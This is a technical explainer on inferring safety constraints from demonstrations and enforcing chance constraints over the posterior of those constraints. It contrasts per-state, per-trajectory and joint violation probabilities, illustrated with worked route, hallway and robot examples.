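# Chance constraints over a posterior of inferred safety constraints

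## Background: inferred constraints and chance constraints

A safety constraint forbids an agent from entering certain situations or taking certain actions, regardless of the reward. Often nobody has written the constraint down, so the agent has to infer it from the behaviour or judgements of people who know it. This usually leaves several candidate constraints that fit the evidence, each with some probability, and the agent must act before it knows which is true. One way to handle this uncertainty is a chance constraint, which allows the agent to follow any plan whose probability of breaking the true constraint is at or below a stated level.

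### Decision processes and forbidden sets

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which models an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It then collects a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with a probability p(s′ | s, a) that depends only on s and a. The dynamics are deterministic if all these probabilities are 0 or 1, and random otherwise. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and it produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions, with total reward r(τ). Without constraints, the task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

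A constraint is a forbidden set C of state-action pairs, and a trajectory violates it if any of its steps lies in C. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a car. A general-purpose model of driving might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The law on a particular road may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may be unable to accelerate the car faster than 4 m/s². The forbidden set contains everything that the general model permits but the law or the engine rules out. It therefore mixes prohibitions with physical impossibilities, which is harmless when the aim is to explain how somebody drives.

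A designer can write down a speed limit, but much of what people expect of a machine is harder to specify. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that has to make toast without breaking the plates. The rule about plates is difficult to formalise, and the robot's owner can easily forget to mention it because a human helper would understand it without being told. A robot with a large repertoire of tasks also has more constraints to obey than a user can practically program (*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, 2018). And some constraints vary from user to user, so nobody can specify all of them in advance (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*).

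Representing the missing rule as a penalty in the reward can fail when the task changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. With one choice of numbers, the shortest path gives a reward of 10, a detour gives 9, and the expert takes the detour. A constraint that forbids the shortest path would explain this choice, but so would a penalty of 1.5, which lowers that path's reward to 8.5. If the task changes so that the detour gives only 8, an agent with the penalty takes the shortest path, while an agent with the constraint still avoids it.

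So researchers try to infer the forbidden set itself from the behavior of people who already respect it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with a cartoon in which an agent can reach its goal by either of two bridges, and the lower one is quicker. An expert takes the upper bridge because it knows there is a lion on the lower one. The agent's simulator contains no lion, but the agent can infer from the expert's choice of the slower route that it should keep off the lower bridge, without knowing why.

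*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes two main families of methods for inferring constraints. Constrained inverse optimal control looks for constraints under which the expert's trajectory satisfies the equations required for local optimality. It needs few demonstrations but typically requires known dynamics. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning alternates between training a policy and revising the constraint until the policy behaves as the expert does. It can handle unknown dynamics but needs a lot of exploration, during which the agent may well violate the constraint it is learning.

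### What demonstrations leave open

The expert's detour is evidence that the lower bridge is unsafe, but it gives the agent no information about a third bridge that was not on anyone's route. In general, Kim and colleagues observe, demonstrations cannot distinguish between two constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits. The literature calls such a constraint unidentifiable. Liu and colleagues illustrate this by drawing a single demonstrated path next to three quite different forbidden regions, each of which would explain it.

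More data helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrations can determine the constraint uniquely, up to a scale factor. Their condition, which they describe as strong, requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, with no policy a mixture of the others. A grid of 81 cells with eight moves in each would need 648 experts with suitably different goals. In practice, an agent should expect to be left with a list of constraint hypotheses C_1, C_2, and so on. Each hypothesis is a candidate for the true constraint, written as the set of state-action pairs that it forbids.

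The cautious response is to avoid every state that any hypothesis forbids. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, explain that this usually fails because the region that is safe under every hypothesis can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces. Their example is a robot arm in a cluttered home, where there are many constraints. Unless the demonstrations happened to reach the limit set by each one, no trajectory is guaranteed to be safe, and the planner returns nothing.

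The cautious rule can forbid every option even when each one is probably safe. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of 100 corridors is off limits but has no idea which. Each of the 100 hypotheses closes a different corridor, so an agent that obeys all of them cannot enter any corridor, even though each is off limits with a probability of only 0.01. This happens because the rule ignores how probable each hypothesis is and treats a remote possibility the same as a near certainty.

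### Bayes' rule over constraint hypotheses

To ask that question, the agent needs a probability for each hypothesis before the data, the prior, and a likelihood, the probability of the observed demonstrations D if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule then gives

w_i = P(C_i | D) = P(D | C_i) P(C_i) / Σ_j P(D | C_j) P(C_j).

The number w_i is the posterior weight of C_i, and the weights sum to 1.

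For the likelihood, Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, which describes an expert who prefers high reward but does not always get the best available. If C is the true constraint, the expert produces the trajectory τ with probability

P(τ | C) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z(C) if C allows τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here Z(C) is the sum of exp(β r) over the trajectories that C allows, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. The parameter β measures how closely the expert pursues reward. At β = 0 the expert picks among the permitted trajectories at random, and as β grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser. The probability of several independent demonstrations is the product of their individual probabilities. The formula is exact only for deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, Scobee and Sastry offer it as an approximation that is good when chance outcomes have little effect on the expert's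 behaviour.

Under this likelihood, a hypothesis that forbids any demonstrated step gets probability zero, so a single demonstration that carelessly violates the true constraint eliminates it permanently. The factors exp(β r) of the demonstrated trajectories are the same for all surviving hypotheses, whose likelihoods therefore differ only through Z(C). Forbidding more trajectories makes Z(C) smaller and the demonstrations more probable, so likelihood alone always favours the most restrictive surviving hypothesis. If every set of state-action pairs is a candidate, that hypothesis forbids everything the expert did not do.

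Researchers limit this tendency in several ways. Scobee and Sastry add one elementary constraint at a time, always the one that explains the most, and stop when the fit no longer improves by more than a threshold. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a similar greedy search over the states that no expert visited. With both methods, the planner receives one constraint and the alternatives are discarded. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep the whole posterior, which a chance constraint requires. A posterior can also use evidence other than demonstrations, such as a user's ranking of trajectories into better and worse groups (Papadimitriou and Brown). Chou and colleagues obtain a posterior from optimality conditions, and *Active Constraint Learning in High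 Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) represents the unknown constraint by a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions).

### An example with three routes

Suppose an expert can reach a destination by a short, medium or side route, for which exp(β r) equals 6, 3 and 1 respectively. The medium route is known to be permitted, but the short and side routes may each be permitted or forbidden, which gives four hypotheses. Each has a prior probability of 0.25. The agent then watches the expert take the medium route twice.

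| Hypothesis | Z(C) | Probability of one medium trip | Probability of two | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_1 forbids neither route | 10 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.051 |
| C_2 forbids the short route | 4 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.319 |
| C_3 forbids the side route | 9 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| C_4 forbids both | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.567 |

Since the priors are equal, each hypothesis's posterior weight is its probability of two medium trips divided by the sum of that column, 1.764. C_2 and C_4 forbid the short route, so the probability that the true constraint forbids it has risen from 0.50 to 0.319 + 0.567 = 0.886. C_3 and C_4 forbid the side route, and the probability that the true constraint does so has risen only from 0.50 to 0.63.

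The expert never took either route, but avoiding the short route is stronger evidence that it is off limits. If neither route were off limits, the expert would take the short one on 60 per cent of trips, so the probability of two trips without it would be only 0.16. The probability of two trips without the side route would be 0.81. Demonstrations are therefore informative mostly about options the expert would otherwise be likely to choose.

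The contrast is sharper with a more skilful expert. Doubling β changes the three values to 36, 9 and 1, and the same two trips then give a probability of 0.959 that the short route is constrained and 0.551 that the side route is. In the limit of a perfect optimiser, one trip establishes that the short route is constrained, but the side route stays at exactly 0.50 after any number of trips, because such an expert would not take it even if it were allowed.

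Experiments show the same pattern. Scobee and Sastry generated 100 demonstrations of reaching the bottom-right corner of a nine-by-nine grid, where the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Their algorithm recovered other constraints but missed this one, because an agent heading for that corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. They also analysed the paths of 16 volunteers who had walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm marked only some of the obstacle's cells, which was enough to make visits to the rest unlikely, and wrongly marked three cells elsewhere.

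In one recent method, Zhang and colleagues fit a local model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, search near each demonstration for simulated trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treat these as examples of forbidden behaviour. The gap remains, and it matters when the agent gets a new task. If the reward changes so that the side route becomes attractive, the agent will favour the route about which the old demonstrations gave the least information. The posterior there stays close to the prior, so the inferred constraints depend heavily on the choice of prior.

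### Chance constraints

The difficulty with obeying every hypothesis has a much older counterpart in operations research. In the 1950s Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds were helping Standard Oil of New Jersey to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil, a problem they described in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958). Demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues later recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972) that the team first modelled the situation as a game against nature, in which the company prepares for the worst weather that an opponent could send within certain limits. They were dissatisfied with this model because it assumed that the weather had "clairvoyant malevolence". The company's policy was also to meet all demand, but some weather would produce more demand than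 it could meet, and the team found that this had already happened several times.

They therefore wanted a way to express a policy as a rule that holds "almost all, but not all, the time". Charnes and Cooper set out the general method in 1959, in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, which gave it its name. In the notation of a modern review, Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, with δ for the permitted level, a chance constraint on a decision x reads

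P( f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The symbol ξ stands for whatever is uncertain, such as next winter's demand, and f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 is the condition that should hold, such as demand not exceeding supply. The planner looks for the cheapest x for which the condition fails with probability at most δ.

Applied to constraint hypotheses, the chance constraint can allow actions that the cautious rule forbids. With δ = 0.05, an agent that uses only one corridor may choose any of the 100, since each is off limits with probability 0.01. In the three-route example, the same δ excludes the short route and the side route, whose violation probabilities are 0.886 and 0.63, and allows the medium route. Setting δ to 0 restores the cautious rule, which requires the agent to obey every hypothesis with positive weight.

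### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The analogy with heating oil is limited because the weather varies randomly from winter to winter, while the true constraint is the same in every episode. Random variation is called aleatoric uncertainty, and in a Markov decision process it comes from the dynamics and the policy. For example, a robot on a wet floor can follow a sound plan and still slide into a forbidden cell. Uncertainty about which constraint is true, such as whether the lion is on the lower bridge, is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge.

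The difference shows up only over repeated episodes. If a shortage occurs in any given winter with probability 0.05, independently of other winters, the company should expect about five shortages in 100 winters. Now suppose that the true constraint forbids a corridor with posterior probability 0.05, and that an agent walks down it in each of 100 episodes without ever learning whether it is forbidden. The expected number of violations is again five, but the actual number is either 0, with probability 0.95, or 100, with probability 0.05.

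The two kinds also respond differently to evidence. One informative demonstration, or a word from the owner, can settle whether the corridor is off limits, but studying the floor will not make it less slippery. The probabilities also come from different sources. A planner can estimate the frequency of cold winters from weather records, whereas the posterior weight of a constraint comes from a prior and a model of the expert, and the agent has no long series of past constraints to check it against.

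### The general problem

Most real tasks contain both kinds of uncertainty. Write C_true for the true constraint, which equals C_i with probability w_i. The agent's problem is then to choose a policy π so as to

maximise E[ r(τ) ] subject to P( τ violates C_true ) ≤ δ,

where τ is the trajectory that π produces, and the probability in the bound covers the random dynamics, the random choices of the policy and the posterior over constraints together. If the agent knows the forbidden set and only the dynamics are random, the uncertainty in the bound is purely aleatoric, as it was for Standard Oil. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent commits to one trajectory, it is purely epistemic. Chou and colleagues plan each trajectory in this second setting: they look for the cheapest one that is safe, under the posterior, with at least a prescribed probability.

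## Violation at one state, along a trajectory and across several constraints

Even for one fixed trajectory under deterministic dynamics, "the probability of a violation" can refer to a single state, to the whole trajectory, or to a trajectory that must satisfy several unknown constraints. These probabilities can differ greatly. For example, a trajectory may be certain to violate a constraint somewhere even though each state, taken alone, is probably safe.

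### Three probabilities for one fixed path

Let τ be a fixed path through T different states s_1, …, s_T, where a "state" may also be a state-action pair. Write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The per-state violation probability of a state s is the total posterior weight of the hypotheses that forbid it:

p(s) = Σ_i w_i 1[s in C_i].

The per-trajectory violation probability is the total weight of the hypotheses that the path breaks anywhere:

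P(τ) = Σ_i w_i 1[τ enters C_i].

To compute the probability that a path violates the constraint, the planner checks the whole path against each hypothesis and adds up the weights of those that the path violates. Each violated hypothesis counts once, even if the path enters its forbidden set at several states.

Often there is more than one unknown constraint. A household robot may have to infer which rooms to stay out of, how fast it may move near people and which objects it must not touch. With m constraints, each hypothesis C_i consists of m forbidden sets C_i^1, …, C_i^m, one for each constraint. The joint violation probability is then

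J(τ) = Σ_i w_i 1[τ enters C_i^k for at least one k].

The literature uses the word "joint" for both of the last two quantities. Geng and Xie call a chance constraint joint when several different conditions must hold together with a stated probability. In robotics the word usually refers to time. For example, *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) uses "joint chance constraint" for a limit that covers all the waypoints of one trajectory. *Joint Chance Constraints in AC Optimal Power Flow* (Baker and Bernstein, 2018) includes both uses, with examples ranging from voltage limits at different points of a power network to one requirement at successive time steps. The mathematics is the same, because both quantities are the probability that at least one of a list of bad events occurs. But a planner can limit one and leave the other unlimited, so "joint"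 here always refers to several constraints.

### Upper and lower bounds

The per-state probabilities do not determine the per-trajectory probability, but they do limit it from both sides. For any hypothesis C_i and any state s_t on the path,

1[s_t in C_i] ≤ 1[τ enters C_i] ≤ Σ_t 1[s_t in C_i].

The first inequality holds because a path that visits a forbidden state has entered the forbidden set. The second holds because a path that enters the set must do so at some state, so at least one term of the sum is 1. Multiplying by w_i and adding over all hypotheses gives

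max_t p(s_t) ≤ P(τ) ≤ Σ_t p(s_t).

The probability of a violation somewhere on the path is therefore at least the violation probability at its riskiest state and at most the sum of the violation probabilities at all its states. The upper limit is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality.

Both limits are attainable. P(τ) equals the largest per-state value if every hypothesis that forbids some state on the path also forbids the riskiest one. It equals the sum if no hypothesis forbids more than one state on the path. So a planner given only the per-state probabilities cannot narrow the range further, except by capping the upper limit at 1.

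The sum Σ_t p(s_t) is the expected number of forbidden states on the path. It equals P(τ) multiplied by the average number of forbidden states on the path when there is at least one, so the union bound overstates the risk by exactly that factor. The bound is nearly exact if a violation typically involves one state, but about 50 times too high if it typically involves 50.

### Twenty uncertain states

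Suppose a robot can reach its goal by crossing a hallway of 20 floor tiles, and each tile is off limits with a posterior probability of 5 per cent. At least three different posteriors fit this description.

In the first case, the owner may want the robot to keep out of the hallway, perhaps because a baby sleeps next door. One hypothesis, with weight 0.05, forbids all 20 tiles, and another, with weight 0.95, forbids none. In the second, each tile may be too loose to bear the robot, independently of the others. In the third, a fragile cable runs under exactly one tile and the robot does not know which, so there are 20 hypotheses with weight 0.05 each.

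| Posterior | Hypotheses | Risk of crossing the hallway | Average number of forbidden tiles, if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for the whole hallway | 2 | 5% | 20 |
| Independent tiles | 2^20, about a million | 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% | 1.56 |
| Exactly one forbidden tile | 20 | 100% | 1 |

At each tile in the hallway, p(s) is the same under all three posteriors, and the expected number of forbidden tiles is always one. Yet crossing the hallway is a modest risk under the first posterior and a certain violation under the third, because the posteriors differ in whether the hypotheses that forbid one tile also forbid the others.

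The 100 corridors described earlier are an example of the third kind. If an agent's errand takes it through five of them, the risk of a violation is 5 per cent, and if it has to visit all 100, a violation is certain.

### Limits on single states

A planner that closes every state with p(s) > δ and lets the agent move freely among the rest guarantees only that P(τ) ≤ Tδ. This bound is 1 or more, and therefore useless, once the path has at least 1/δ uncertain states. With δ = 5 per cent, the planner leaves the hallway open under all three posteriors, including the one under which crossing it is certain to break the constraint. A filter that checks each action separately has the same weakness, because the risks it permits can add up over an episode.

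The same problem arises in control engineering when motion and obstacles are uncertain. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, note that chance constraints imposed separately at each moment do not bound the probability of a violation over the whole planning horizon. They instead find the worst moment of each possible trajectory, then limit the risk over those worst moments.

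*Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) nevertheless argues that a planner should check the bound at each configuration of the robot, because the usual ways of combining collision probabilities along a path are overly conservative. They are, as the next examples show, but the planner then guarantees the stated bound only at each configuration, not over the whole path. A user who hears that "the collision probability is below 5 per cent" will probably assume that the figure covers the whole trip.

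### The union bound and its cost

The standard way to limit the probability of violation along a path is to set per-state limits that add up to δ. For a total of 5 per cent over 20 states, equal shares allow 0.25 per cent per state. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) divides a limit for the whole trajectory equally among its time steps. The method is popular because it replaces one difficult condition on the entire path with a simple condition at each step, which an optimiser can handle separately. It is also safe whatever the correlations between states, since the upper bound above holds for every posterior.

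Equal shares leave some of the permitted risk unused. Suppose that 15 of the 20 tiles are certainly safe and the other five are each off limits with probability 1 per cent. These risks add up to exactly the 5 per cent limit, but each of the five exceeds its share of 0.25 per cent, so a planner with equal shares rejects the path. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, therefore let the planner choose the shares. Their motivating example is a small passenger aircraft that must keep its risk of entering a no-fly zone or a storm below 0.001 per cent. The planner can assign most of that risk to the few stretches where the aircraft has reason to fly close to an obstacle. This approach is still used. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) splits its joint constraints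 by Boole's inequality and limits the total of the shares.

But the hallway's per-state probabilities add up to 100 per cent however the allowance is divided, so the planner refuses to cross under all three posteriors. With δ = 5 per cent, refusing is correct for independent tiles and for the hidden cable. It is a mistake when one rule covers the whole hallway, because the true risk is then within the limit.

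The first posterior is typical when states become forbidden for a common reason, and a single unknown boundary is the clearest case. Suppose a car's posterior for an unknown speed limit is normal, with a mean of 100 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h. A trip breaks the limit exactly when its highest speed does, so P(τ) equals the per-state probability at the fastest moment, which is the lower bound. At a steady 83.6 km/h the risk is 5 per cent, however long the trip lasts. A planner that checks the speed at 20 points and uses the union bound to divide the 5 per cent equally among them must keep the car to 71.9 km/h. With 1,000 points, the permitted speed falls to 61.1 km/h, although the road and the posterior have not changed.

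Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, analysed this dependence on the number of checks for robots whose own motion is uncertain. In one of their simulated environments, the true probability of a collision was about 1 per cent, but the probabilities at the waypoints added up to about 23 per cent. They explain that if every point of the path has a collision probability of at least some positive ε, then k waypoints give a sum of at least kε, which grows without limit as k increases. With enough waypoints, a planner that relies on the sum rejects every path. The same argument applies to an uncertain constraint wherever p(s) stays above some positive ε along a stretch of the path.

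Overestimating the risk many times over need not hurt performance much. Janson and colleagues note that the tails of a normal distribution fall off so quickly that a robot can often make a path much safer by moving slightly further from an obstacle. Similarly, cutting the car's permitted risk per check by a factor of 50 slows it by only 11 km/h. The effect is large when the extra caution rules out a whole route, or every route. This happens in the hallway, where a robot must either cross a tile or avoid it and has no way to cross more cautiously.

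A simulation by Lew and colleagues gives some idea of how conservative Boole's inequality is in a task closer to one with an unknown constraint. A drone carries a load of unknown mass past three obstacles of unknown shape. The mass and shapes stay fixed throughout an episode, but random disturbances also push the drone. Lew and colleagues compared their own planner, which judges whole sampled trajectories, with one that uses Boole's inequality and optimises the shares of risk. With a permitted risk of 10 per cent, their planner violated the constraint in 5.6 per cent of flights and had a control cost of 54.0, while the planner using Boole's inequality violated it in 2.3 per cent and had a control cost of 61.8. When the permitted risk was 30 per cent, the planner using Boole's inequality violated the constraint in only 6 per cent of flights.

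The comparison does not isolate the effect of the union bound, because the second planner also approximated the drone's position by a normal distribution and the first enforced a requirement stricter than a chance constraint. With a permitted risk of 5 per cent, the second planner's flights did better on the planning objective. Still, a planner that uses only a fifth of its permitted risk, even after optimising the shares, is more cautious than it needs to be, partly because it ignores correlations.

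### Tighter bounds from pairs of states

The inclusion-exclusion formula exactly corrects the sum of the per-state probabilities. It subtracts the probability that both states are forbidden for every pair, adds back the probability that all three are forbidden for every triple, and so on. For 20 states, the correction has 1,048,555 terms. Baker and Bernstein shorten it by training a classifier to recognise impossible events, since every term containing one is zero.

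*Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016) subtracts an overlap from the sum and, when the overlap is too hard to compute, estimates it from the individual probabilities alone. The estimate is usually zero when there are many events or the probabilities are small, and the bound is then no better than Boole's. No estimate based only on individual probabilities can avoid this, because the third hallway has the same per-state probabilities as the first but no overlaps.

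Knowing the probabilities for neighbouring pairs helps much more. If a path breaks the constraint, there is a first forbidden state on it, and the state before that one was permitted. Hence

P(τ) ≤ p(s_1) + Σ_{t≥2} P(s_t is forbidden and s_{t−1} is not).

The right-hand side is the expected number of times the path enters the forbidden set, whereas the union bound is the expected number of forbidden states on the path. For the hallway, the right-hand side is 5 per cent under the first posterior, 95 per cent under the second and 100 per cent under the third. It is exact whenever the path enters the forbidden set at most once, however finely the planner divides the path.

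Janson and colleagues tested a related method for motion planning, which multiplies the probabilities of safety at successive waypoints, each conditional on the robot having been safe at the one before. In the environment where the plain sum gave a collision probability of 23 per cent, this method gave 2 per cent, against a true value of 1 per cent, though in other examples it was wrong by a factor of five or more. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) makes a similar simplification by assuming that, at each step, a new collision can happen only in the area the robot has newly swept.

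With a finite list of constraint hypotheses, however, the planner can evaluate a given path without these approximations. It can compute P(τ) from its definition by checking the path against each hypothesis. If the list is too long, it can sample hypotheses according to their weights and calculate the proportion that the path violates. Both methods account for correlations because each check uses one complete hypothesis. With a Gaussian process, which has infinitely many possible constraints, an exact trajectory probability requires the correlations between states as well as the separate values p(s).

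### Feasibility as a product over steps

Many methods that learn constraints from demonstrations learn a function φ(s, a) between 0 and 1 that measures how acceptable each state-action pair is, rather than passing a list of hypotheses to the planner. They score a trajectory by multiplying the values of φ along it. Anwar and colleagues introduced a score of this kind to replace the indicator in the maximum-entropy likelihood, which is 1 for a permitted trajectory and 0 for any other. The product is correct if every value of φ is exactly 0 or 1, since one forbidden step makes it zero, but the neural network that computes φ only outputs values strictly between 0 and 1.

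*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo et al., 2022) interprets φ(s, a) as the probability that the action is safe and defines the cost of a trajectory as 1 − Π φ(s, a), with the product taken over its steps. If φ = 1 − p, this cost equals the per-trajectory violation probability only when the states are independent. The formula gives the hallway a risk of 64 per cent under all three posteriors. It also counts each step spent in one place as new risk, so it gives the same 64 per cent for a robot that waits on a single tile for 20 steps, when the true risk is 5 per cent.

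The product can therefore be too high or too low, unlike the sum, which is never too low. Janson and colleagues make this objection to multiplying probabilities along a path. For a strict limit, though, the danger of underestimating the risk is small. Since p ≤ −ln(1 − p) for any probability p below 1, a path that satisfies 1 − Π(1 − p(s_t)) ≤ δ also satisfies

P(τ) ≤ Σ_t p(s_t) ≤ −ln(1 − δ).

For δ = 5 per cent the right-hand side is 5.13 per cent. So if the per-state probabilities are right, a planner that limits the product score to 5 per cent can exceed that risk by at most 0.13 percentage points, whatever the correlations. At limits this small the product score is nearly equal to the union bound, and its main fault is the same excessive caution. It seriously underestimates the risk only when the limit is loose, as in the third hallway, where it gives 64 per cent for a certain violation.

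These scores were not necessarily meant as probabilities either. Anwar and colleagues want a classifier that is close to 0 on forbidden steps and close to 1 elsewhere, and they set the permitted average cost of a trajectory to a very small positive number only because a limit of zero would leave no policy available. Independence becomes a substantive assumption when we treat φ as a posterior probability and that small number as δ. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the product for a lane change, with φ as the fraction of people who would judge a step safe, but adds that a trajectory's feasibility need not have this form.

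### The mean constraint

Another common practice is to compute a posterior over constraints but give the planner only its mean. Subramanian and colleagues write that earlier Bayesian methods approximate the posterior with a simpler family of distributions, because it has no convenient formula, and return the mean constraint as a single estimate. They object that this mean is not guaranteed to be at least as restrictive as the true constraint.

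For forbidden sets, the mean of 1[s in C_i] over the posterior is Σ_i w_i 1[s in C_i], which is p(s). The mean constraint is therefore the map of per-state probabilities, and it contains no information about which states the same hypothesis forbids. All three hallways have the same mean constraint, so no calculation from it alone can distinguish a risk of 5 per cent from one of 100 per cent. Rounding the map makes this worse, because a planner that forbids a state only when p(s) exceeds one half allows every state in all three hallways.

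The order of the operations is what matters. Let φ_i(s) be 1 if hypothesis C_i permits s and 0 if it forbids it. A planner that first multiplies along the path and then averages over hypotheses obtains

Σ_i w_i Π_t φ_i(s_t) = 1 − P(τ),

which is the correct probability that the path is safe. A planner that first averages at each state and then multiplies obtains Π_t (1 − p(s_t)), the product score with its assumption of independence. An average is thus harmless if it is an average over verdicts on whole trajectories.

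Some approximations lose the correlations before any averaging. The variational method in Liu and colleagues' benchmark represents uncertainty with a separate Beta distribution (over numbers between 0 and 1) for each state-action pair. A neural network supplies the parameters, so similar pairs tend to get similar distributions, but the model has no term for whether two pairs are forbidden together. Drawing a value separately for every tile would produce something like the second hallway even if the truth resembled the first. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose a hierarchical version of their Bayesian method that infers constraints locally in parts of the domain and then combines the results. Computing a trajectory probability from such a method would still require knowing how the uncertainty in one part is related to the uncertainty in the next.

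### Several constraints learned from the same demonstrations

The bounds for one constraint carry over to several. If P_k(τ) is the per-trajectory violation probability of constraint k alone, the same proof gives

max_k P_k(τ) ≤ J(τ) ≤ Σ_k P_k(τ).

If the risk of violating each of three constraints is limited to 5 per cent, the risk of violating at least one can be as high as 15 per cent. To keep the total risk over a whole trajectory to 5 per cent, the union bound can be used to divide that allowance equally among all pairs of constraint and state. With three constraints and 20 states, each pair is allowed 0.083 per cent.

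Constraints that are independent under the prior become correlated when the agent infers them from the same demonstrations, so it can't simply learn each one separately and multiply the probabilities of obeying them. In the three-route example, the constraints "the short route is forbidden" and "the side route is forbidden" are independent under the prior. After the expert's two trips by the medium route, the probability that the side route is forbidden is 0.64 if the short route is also forbidden and 0.55 if the short route is permitted.

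The reason is Z(C), the sum over permitted routes. Banning the side route lowers this sum by 1. If the short route is already banned, the sum falls from 4 to 3, which makes two medium trips 1.78 times as probable. If the short route is allowed, the sum falls from 10 to 9, which makes them only 1.23 times as probable. The evidence for one ban therefore depends on whether the other is in force. For an agent that must use both routes, the joint violation probability is 0.949, whereas it would be 0.958 if the two bans were independent.

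That difference is negligible, but it can be larger and in the opposite direction. Suppose the quickest path through a house crosses a rug and then the kitchen, and a perfectly efficient expert walks around both. The owner may have a rule about the rug, a rule about the kitchen, or both, each with an independent prior probability of 0.1. Since the expert would have taken the quickest path if it were allowed, at least one rule must exist, and the posterior probability of each is 0.1/0.19 = 0.53. A later plan that crosses both the rug and the kitchen is certain to break a rule, but treating the two posteriors as independent gives a risk of only 78 per cent. They are not independent, because either rule would explain the detour, and learning that one does not exist would make the other certain.

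Constraints can also fail together because they depend on the same unknown quantity. If a robot does not know how much clearance its owner wants, it may be too close to the table, the vase and the wall at the same time. Baker and Bernstein give a similar example from a power network, where two neighbouring solar installations tend to exceed their voltage limits in the same conditions. If the two violations nearly always coincide, the probability that at least one occurs is about the same as the probability of each, yet the union bound with equal shares allows each constraint only half the total permitted risk.

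In Hou and Roald's *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020), every generator in the network adjusts to the same total mismatch between supply and demand, so the generators' outputs are perfectly correlated. Hou and Roald solve a simple version of the problem with a safety margin and count how often the solution breaks at least one constraint in a large set of samples. They then adjust the margin until this joint violation rate matches the permitted one, which avoids dividing the allowance among the constraints. A planner with a posterior over constraints could do the same with sampled hypotheses, provided each sample contains a forbidden set for every constraint, all drawn jointly.

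One can also merge the constraints before planning. A path that must avoid the sets C_i^1, …, C_i^m must avoid their union, which is a single forbidden set. For conditions of the form f_k ≤ 0, Geng and Xie describe the corresponding step as requiring the largest f_k to be at most zero. They warn that the merged condition may lose the structure that made the separate ones easy to solve. This loss does not matter for a planner that only needs to check a given path, and J(τ) is as easy to compute as P(τ). It is essential to keep the weight of each combination of forbidden sets, because separate posteriors for the m constraints do not determine it.

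### When a limit on each state is appropriate

Sometimes people care about the per-state probability itself. Suppose a delivery robot crosses 20 front gardens, each with a different owner, and each owner objects with probability 5 per cent. Each owner then has a 5 per cent risk of an unwelcome robot in the garden, regardless of how many other gardens are on the round or whether the owners tend to agree. If the limit is meant to cap each person's risk at δ, p(s) ≤ δ expresses it exactly.

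A limit on the whole trajectory would give each owner stricter protection merely because the robot had more customers. To keep the probability of offending anybody below 5 per cent, the union bound would allow a risk of 0.25 per cent per garden on a round of 20 and 0.0025 per cent on a round of 2,000. The correlations still matter to whoever runs the service, since the robot could offend all 20 owners at once if they share a local custom, but this is separate from what the robot owes each owner.

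If harm accumulates with each violation, the sum Σ_t p(s_t) is the right quantity to limit. When a robot with dirty wheels marks every tile it enters but should have avoided, the sum is exactly the expected number of marks, which is one in each of the three hallways. The per-trajectory probability is appropriate when the first violation does most of the damage, for instance because the robot breaks down or the owner stops trusting it.

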